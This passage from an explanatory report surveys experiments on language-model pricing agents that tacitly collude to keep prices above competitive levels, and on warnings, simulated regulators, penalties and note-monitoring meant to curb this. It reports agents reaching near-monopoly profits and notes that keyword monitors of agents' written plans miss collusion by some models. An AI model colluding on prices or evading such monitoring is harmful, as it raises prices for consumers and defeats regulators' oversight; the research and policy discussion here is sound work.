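The researchers then compared two sets of instructions that differed by a few lines. One included "you should not take actions which undermine profitability", and the other "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". In 21 runs with each, both led to prices above the competitive level. The profitability wording, in which an inspector would find nothing improper, led to higher prices, and profits in many of those runs were nearly as high as a single owner would earn.

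Agents with the profitability wording also wrote more about avoiding price wars. To test whether the notes affected prices, Fish and colleagues rewound the simulation, replaced an agent's notes with others that warned against a price war, and resumed the run. Prices were then substantially higher.

In practice, the language models punished price cuts only mildly. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) reports the estimates from the original experiment. When a rival cut its price by 10 cents, an agent cut its own by about 1 cent in the next round, after controlling for the agent's own last price. The Q-learning programs had cut their prices by about 13%. The language models may therefore have kept prices high more through caution than through retaliation. Fish and colleagues ran the original tests on GPT-4 and found similar results with GPT-5.2, a much more capable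 model.

### Markets with different models

Real sellers will probably buy pricing tools from different companies. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, simulated this with four sellers and the cheapest versions of Gemini, Claude, GPT and DeepSeek, with reasoning off or at the minimum. Each combination of models ran 20 times for 200 rounds. The competitive price in this market is 1.33, and a single owner of all four sellers would charge 2.05. The profit gain is again 0% at competitive profits and 100% at the single owner's.

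| Models running the four sellers | Profit gain | Average price | Runs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude only | 79% | 1.91 | 19 of 20 |
| Gemini only | 72% | 2.29 | 19 of 20 |
| DeepSeek only | 24% | 1.51 | 14 of 20 |
| GPT only | −15% | 2.62 | 0 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | 2.08 | 20 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 73% | 1.82 | 14 of 20 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 33% | 1.56 | 16 of 20 |
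| One of each | 2% | 1.41 | 5 of 20 |

The GPT sellers earned less than competitive profits because their prices usually drifted so high that customers bought nothing. A regulator who looked only at profits would have mistaken this market for a competitive one.

The pairing of Gemini and Claude is most relevant to the claim that separate systems can together cause harm. Among American landlords, signs of coordination appeared only between users of the same product. Gemini and Claude come from different companies, had no shared supplier, and communicated only through prices, yet they got 92% of the way to monopoly profits.

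A test of one model on its own could easily miss this. DeepSeek sellers had a profit gain of 24% when they competed only with copies of themselves, 87% when they shared a market with Gemini, and 12% in the market with one of each model. An inspector who tested DeepSeek only against copies of itself would conclude that it was fairly competitive, which would be wrong for the market it shared with Gemini.

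The seller that pushed prices up also gained less than its rivals. Gemini opened at 3.00 in every run and usually ended with the highest price, while DeepSeek settled a few cents below it and took more customers. In their shared markets, DeepSeek's profit gain was 87% and Gemini's was 59%. Lee points out that a law that holds the price leader liable would penalise the seller that profited least.

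This might also weaken collusion over time. A seller using Gemini would have a reason to switch to DeepSeek, and if all four switched, the profit gain would fall to 24%. Lee didn't let sellers choose their models, so this is a guess. The experiment used one prompt and the cheapest models, and none of the differences between a mixed market and its same-model counterparts is statistically significant after Lee's main correction for testing seven mixtures at once.

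### One person among the agents

Some sellers will go on setting prices by hand. Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan (2025) studied this case with a mathematical model in *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems*. In the model, the cheapest seller makes the sale, the product costs nothing to make, and the highest possible price is 1. The AI agents follow strategies that none of them would gain by abandoning. The person setting prices by hand learns well enough that their average regret shrinks towards zero.

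Suppose ten agents share the market at a price of 1. The one that earns least gets at most 0.10 a round, so its owner will keep it only if setting prices by hand would earn no more than that. But if the other agents kept their prices high, a person could earn more by charging slightly less. The agents must therefore have strategies that bring prices down when someone leaves. After the lowest earner among N sellers switches to manual pricing, the average price is at most about:

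(ln N + 1) ÷ N

The limit is 0.85 with two sellers, 0.52 with five and 0.33 with ten. If several people set prices by hand, the limit depends only on how many of them there are, and with three it falls to about 0.41.

The reassuring result fails if the agents can recognise which seller is a person and choose new strategies. They then no longer have to make leaving unattractive, and the price can stay close to 1 however many sellers there are. Language models that respond to what they observe may be better than fixed pricing rules at recognising a person and changing strategy, so the result is least certain for the most capable agents.

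Laboratory evidence, like the German petrol data, is consistent with the basic model. Collina and colleagues cite two laboratory studies in which prices rose as more sellers used algorithms. They also cite a third in which prices could be lower in markets that mixed people and algorithms than in markets with people alone.

### Warnings and penalties

If agents can follow instructions, the simplest constraint on each system is to tell it not to collude. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested this in markets where two companies decide how much of several products to make. Agents in an earlier version of this market had learned to divide the products between them. Across 90 runs, banning collusion in the agents' instructions brought no reliable improvement.

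The researchers also tried enforcement from outside the agents. A public set of rules listed each company's possible states, the evidence that would move it from one state to another, the sanctions, and how it could return to good standing. For example, a company might go from good standing to a warning to a fine, then return after several clean rounds. One program looked for signs of collusion in the public market results, and another applied only the sanctions in the published rules. Neither changed the agents' decisions directly. Severe collusion fell from 50% of runs (45) to 5.6% (five).

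Garra compared a warning with a simulated regulator in the market that Fish and colleagues had used, with the model DeepSeek-V3.1 and the same two sets of instructions. In each round, the regulator compared the average price with the competitive price and the single owner's price. The higher the average, the greater the assumed chance of detection. The regulator also kept a running total of each seller's past overcharges, and each agent then saw:

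reported profit = actual profit − (chance of detection × accumulated overcharges)

If a seller earned 30 in a round and had built up 20 in overcharges, a 10% chance of detection would cut its reported profit to 28. The agents knew nothing about the formula. Garra searched their notes for words such as "fine" and "penalty" and found no clear sign that the agents had identified a regulator.

| Condition | Average price with the profitability wording | Average price with the undercutting wording |
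|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 1.73 | 1.40 |
| Warning that someone monitors the market | 1.58 | 1.45 |
| Simulated penalties | 1.51 | 1.43 |
| Third seller that charges random prices | 1.33 | 1.29 |

The competitive price was 1.47, or 1.38 with the third seller. Under the profitability wording, the warning removed more than half of the excess over the competitive price, and the penalties removed most of it. By the end, the penalties took less than 5% of the sellers' profits on average. The third seller pushed prices below the competitive level, but to copy this, a regulator would have to put a real business into the market.

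These results come from only seven runs per condition, and the regulator had the advantage of knowing the competitive price, which real regulators don't know. Uncertainty about sellers' costs was also the biggest gap in the regret audit.

Even without a regulator, the undercutting wording lowered prices more than the warning or the penalties did under the profitability wording. Instructions can therefore strongly affect these agents, although a ban may be the wrong kind of instruction. However, the seller writes the instructions, and the undercutting wording also lowered the seller's profits.

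### Why general agents may be harder to correct

A regulator can track petrol margins every day and knows who owns each station, but agents that perform many kinds of task have no single outcome to track. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cite a survey by Idowu and others that describes further problems. It may be unclear which agent caused a harm, an agent may change its identity, and harmful collusion can look like useful cooperation. For example, if two delivery companies' agents agree to serve different streets, customers might gain from shorter routes or lose because only one company now serves each street.

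Some harms also involve no price. For example, agents can each disclose harmless information that becomes sensitive when combined. One company's agent might confirm that an employee is away every Tuesday, while another company's agent confirms that a certain clinic sees patients only on Tuesdays. Together, these facts could suggest that the employee is a patient there, but neither company's records would show the problem.

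Clear outcomes and known owners didn't make petrol margins easy to bring down, so regulators will probably do worse with harms they can't measure.

### Why agents may be easier to limit one by one

General agents also have features that could make per-system constraints work better. Pricing rules and Q-learning tables contain no explanation of what they do, while a language model writes down plans that an inspector can read. The rewinding experiment by Fish and colleagues shows that these written plans can affect prices.

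But the notes can mislead. In Lee's experiment, words such as "collude" or "collusion" appeared in 34% of the DeepSeek agents' notes and 0.1% of the GPT agents', pooled over all the markets. A monitor searching for those words would have flagged the DeepSeek agents but not the GPT agents, although the market with only GPT sellers had the highest prices. Four of the 20 markets with only Gemini sellers stayed at the opening price of 3.00. The agents described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium, but each earned less than half of what it would have under competition.

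AI companies also have the advantage that a few of them supply the models many sellers use. Lee found that the tendency to collude varies with the model. A company could test its model in simulated markets before release, alongside copies of itself and rivals' models, and retrain it if prices rose. Like the settlement with RealPage, retraining could affect many sellers at once, although those sellers could switch to another supplier.

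### Rules for the markets where agents meet

Proposals aimed at the owner of a single agent mostly concern the owner's responsibility for what the agent does. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, a senior antitrust official at the US Department of Justice, as saying, "'The model did it' is not compliance." A company that had to explain its agent's prices would have a reason to test the agent and choose its instructions carefully. But courts would still need a way to tell whether a price was too high, and two sellers with defensible instructions could end up with high prices.

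Kulveit and colleagues suggest rules for whole economies, including mandatory human oversight of critical decisions, limits on what AI systems may own, and taxes on revenue from AI. They expect these to serve mostly as stopgaps, because companies have more reason to get around a rule when it costs them more, and a country that adopts it alone may fall behind. They write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process as a whole.

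Tomašev and others, whose work on "distributional" safety concerns groups of agents rather than single ones, propose infrastructure for the markets themselves. As Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues summarise it, safe economies of agents need market rules that make good behaviour pay, along with:

- a permanent cryptographic identity for each agent
- a record of its activity that nobody can alter
- contracts in code that check whether it stayed within its task

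On the road with two petrol stations, a permanent identity would stop a fined agent from coming back under a new name. The record would give an auditor the prices and sales needed to calculate regret. The contracts would help less, because an agent that charges 10 cents instead of 7 has stayed within its task. Prices would fall only if the market rules made high prices unprofitable, as the penalties did in Garra's simulation.

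If every agent could read the record, the record could also help them respond to one another's price cuts, as Germany's public price feed may already do for pricing software. A record that only the regulator could read would avoid this. But the agents may belong to companies in different countries, privacy laws may limit what those companies can share, and there may be no authority they all trust to keep the record.
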